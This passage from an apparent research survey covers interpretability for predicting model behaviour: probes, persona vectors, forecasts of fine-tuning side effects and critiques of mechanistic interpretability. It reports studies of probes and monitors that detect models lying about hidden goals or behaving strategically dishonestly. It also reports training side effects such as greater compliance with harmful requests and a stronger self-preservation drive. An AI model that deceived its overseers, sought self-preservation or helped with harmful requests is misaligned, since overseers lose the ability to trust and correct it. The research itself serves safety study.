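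So a prediction can sometimes rest on a correlation instead of the second claim in the chain, if researchers have many similar models whose behaviour they already know. But developers rarely have 270 versions of a large model, and a correlation found in one group of models may fail in another. Evidence of causal use is more useful when researchers have only one model to study.

The experiment also shows that causal tests on familiar inputs alone can miss how a model handles new ones. Equalising the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, despite its large effects on new strings. Some models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, classified new strings by their first symbol alone, though they didn't do this with familiar strings.

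*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, a competition now under way in which entrants have to predict whether a model that solved a mathematical olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. With an 8-billion-weight model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier that used the model's uncertainty 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both estimates are rough, but they show that simple probes are far from predicting this reliably.

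Probes also do not always beat people or programs that only read a model's text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes earlier comparisons as mixed. Probes matched or beat text monitors at several tasks, including detecting strategic dishonesty, but access to a model's internals did not help an automated auditor find misaligned behaviour. The paper's own probes, trained on a wider range of falsehoods, detected models lying about a hidden goal, which earlier probes had failed to do.

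### Forecasting the effects of training

The predictions so far have been for a model with fixed weights. Developers also want to know how further training will change a model. Internal directions may help, because developers can use them to measure the training data before training on it.

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for character traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. To find one, they had a model produce answers that did and didn't show the trait, and subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first. When they fine-tuned models on various datasets, the shift in a model's activations along a persona vector correlated strongly with how much the model showed the trait afterwards.

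That correlation is a diagnosis, since someone could also just question the trained model. But Chen and colleagues also made forecasts. For each training prompt, they compared the answer in the dataset with the one the model would have given by itself:

ΔP = average of (a_data − a_own) · v

Here v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, and the other two vectors are the average activations for the answers in the data and for the model's own answers. If the answers in the data average 3.0 along the direction for flattery and the model's own answers average 1.2, ΔP is 1.8. When ΔP is high, training on this data is likely to make the model more flattering.

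The forecast depends on training moving the model roughly in the direction of the difference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers some evidence that it can, in a case where the data don't mention the trait. One model, instructed to have a trait, wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model was trained on them. During training, the second model's activations shifted more and more along the first model's direction for the trait. When the numbers were written without the instruction, the similarity between the shift and that direction stayed at about 0.1.

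Developers could also watch for such shifts during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) identified directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, before fine-tuning began. At each checkpoint, it measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction. This method assumes that a direction still represents the same trait after the weights have changed.

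*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tries to predict from 150 random directions how well a model will behave on particular questions after fine-tuning. If random directions predict this as well as a direction for malice does, the prediction doesn't depend on having found the model's concept of malice.

Behavioural experiments set a high standard for any of these methods. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show 24 traits, one at a time, and measured what happened to the other 23. Some of the side effects were unwelcome. Training on examples of cooperation made models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience strengthened their drive for self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues then compared several ways of forecasting such side effects:

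| Forecast based on | Correlation with the actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |

The best forecast came from running the experiment on a different model, which gives some support to Park's preference for experiments over inspection. It also shows that an experiment can be useful without the same model or the exact conditions of later use. The third row shows that much of the change was the same whichever trait the researchers trained, so an internal direction can seem to forecast side effects well just because the model drifts that way whatever the trait. The main comparison didn't include a forecast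 from activations. Persona vectors would be more convincing if they beat the forecasts in the first three rows on the same data.

### The case against mechanistic explanation

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argues that researchers should stop expecting much from attempts to explain models neuron by neuron. Like Park, they start from complex systems, noting that meteorologists don't trace every molecule of air and psychologists don't add up the contributions of single neurons.

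One argument against relying on short explanations of a model is based on compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use has to fit into about a paragraph. If so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, a much smaller model should have been enough. A short explanation therefore has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

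Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott point to the field's record:

- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter to a network, barely changed when researchers gave some of its layers random weights.
- A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different ones in another dataset.
- Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model that handled one task. These parts then explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.
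- SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025.

The compression argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, which can be short because it ignores the rest, as in the four aces example. But the warning about unusual cases applies even to one behaviour. In the study by Li and colleagues, the first-symbol shortcut appeared only on unfamiliar strings, so an accurate summary of the models' ordinary behaviour would have left it out.

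The record justifies low expectations of any single new method, but the essay is too harsh in calling the returns "roughly nonexistent". Huang and colleagues predicted errors better by using earlier work on how models solve particular tasks, including the circuit for sentences with two names. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also objects to critics who treat the field as mere analysis, because the field's best techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models.

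Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or control a model. Persona vectors are close to this approach. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore accept that activations carry usable information about traits such as honesty, and their argument is about which level to study. But directions have to pass the same tests as neurons and circuits. For example, attempts to correct missed medical hazards by adding a direction mostly failed, even though a probe could detect the hazards.

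### What plateaus would imply

Noise correction would help with prediction by supporting the third claim in the chain, stability. If later layers suppress small disturbances, a model's behaviour should stay the same throughout a region of activations and change abruptly at its edge. Testing one input would then also help predict the model's behaviour on other inputs whose activations lie in the same region.

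The same flatness makes the change harder to predict. The simple correcting function from earlier returns 0 for readings of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, so someone who tried only those might conclude that the signal has no effect. At 0.75 the function returns 1. Similarly, a steering vector that does nothing at low strengths can change the answer completely at a higher one, and measurements well inside the flat region may not reveal this.

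Researchers could instead measure how far an activation is from the edge of its region, by disturbing it in many directions and recording how far it can move before the late layers change. A model should be less predictable on inputs whose activations are close to an edge. But distance in activation space doesn't match the amount of change in wording. A long paraphrase may keep the activation in the same region, while adding the word "not" may move it into another. Random disturbances also poorly predict the effects of real changes to the input.

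Value probing is close to a test of this idea, since it gives a low score to activations that lie between two values of a variable. It predicted errors well when Huang and colleagues added typing errors to PriceTag (0.870), but poorly when they changed the language of the sentences with two names (0.611). In the second case, some wrong answers may have come from activations deep inside a region, and noise correction would only make such answers more stable. A more direct test would measure the distance to the edge for many prompts, reword each prompt in several ways, and check whether the answers that change are the ones that started closest to the edge.
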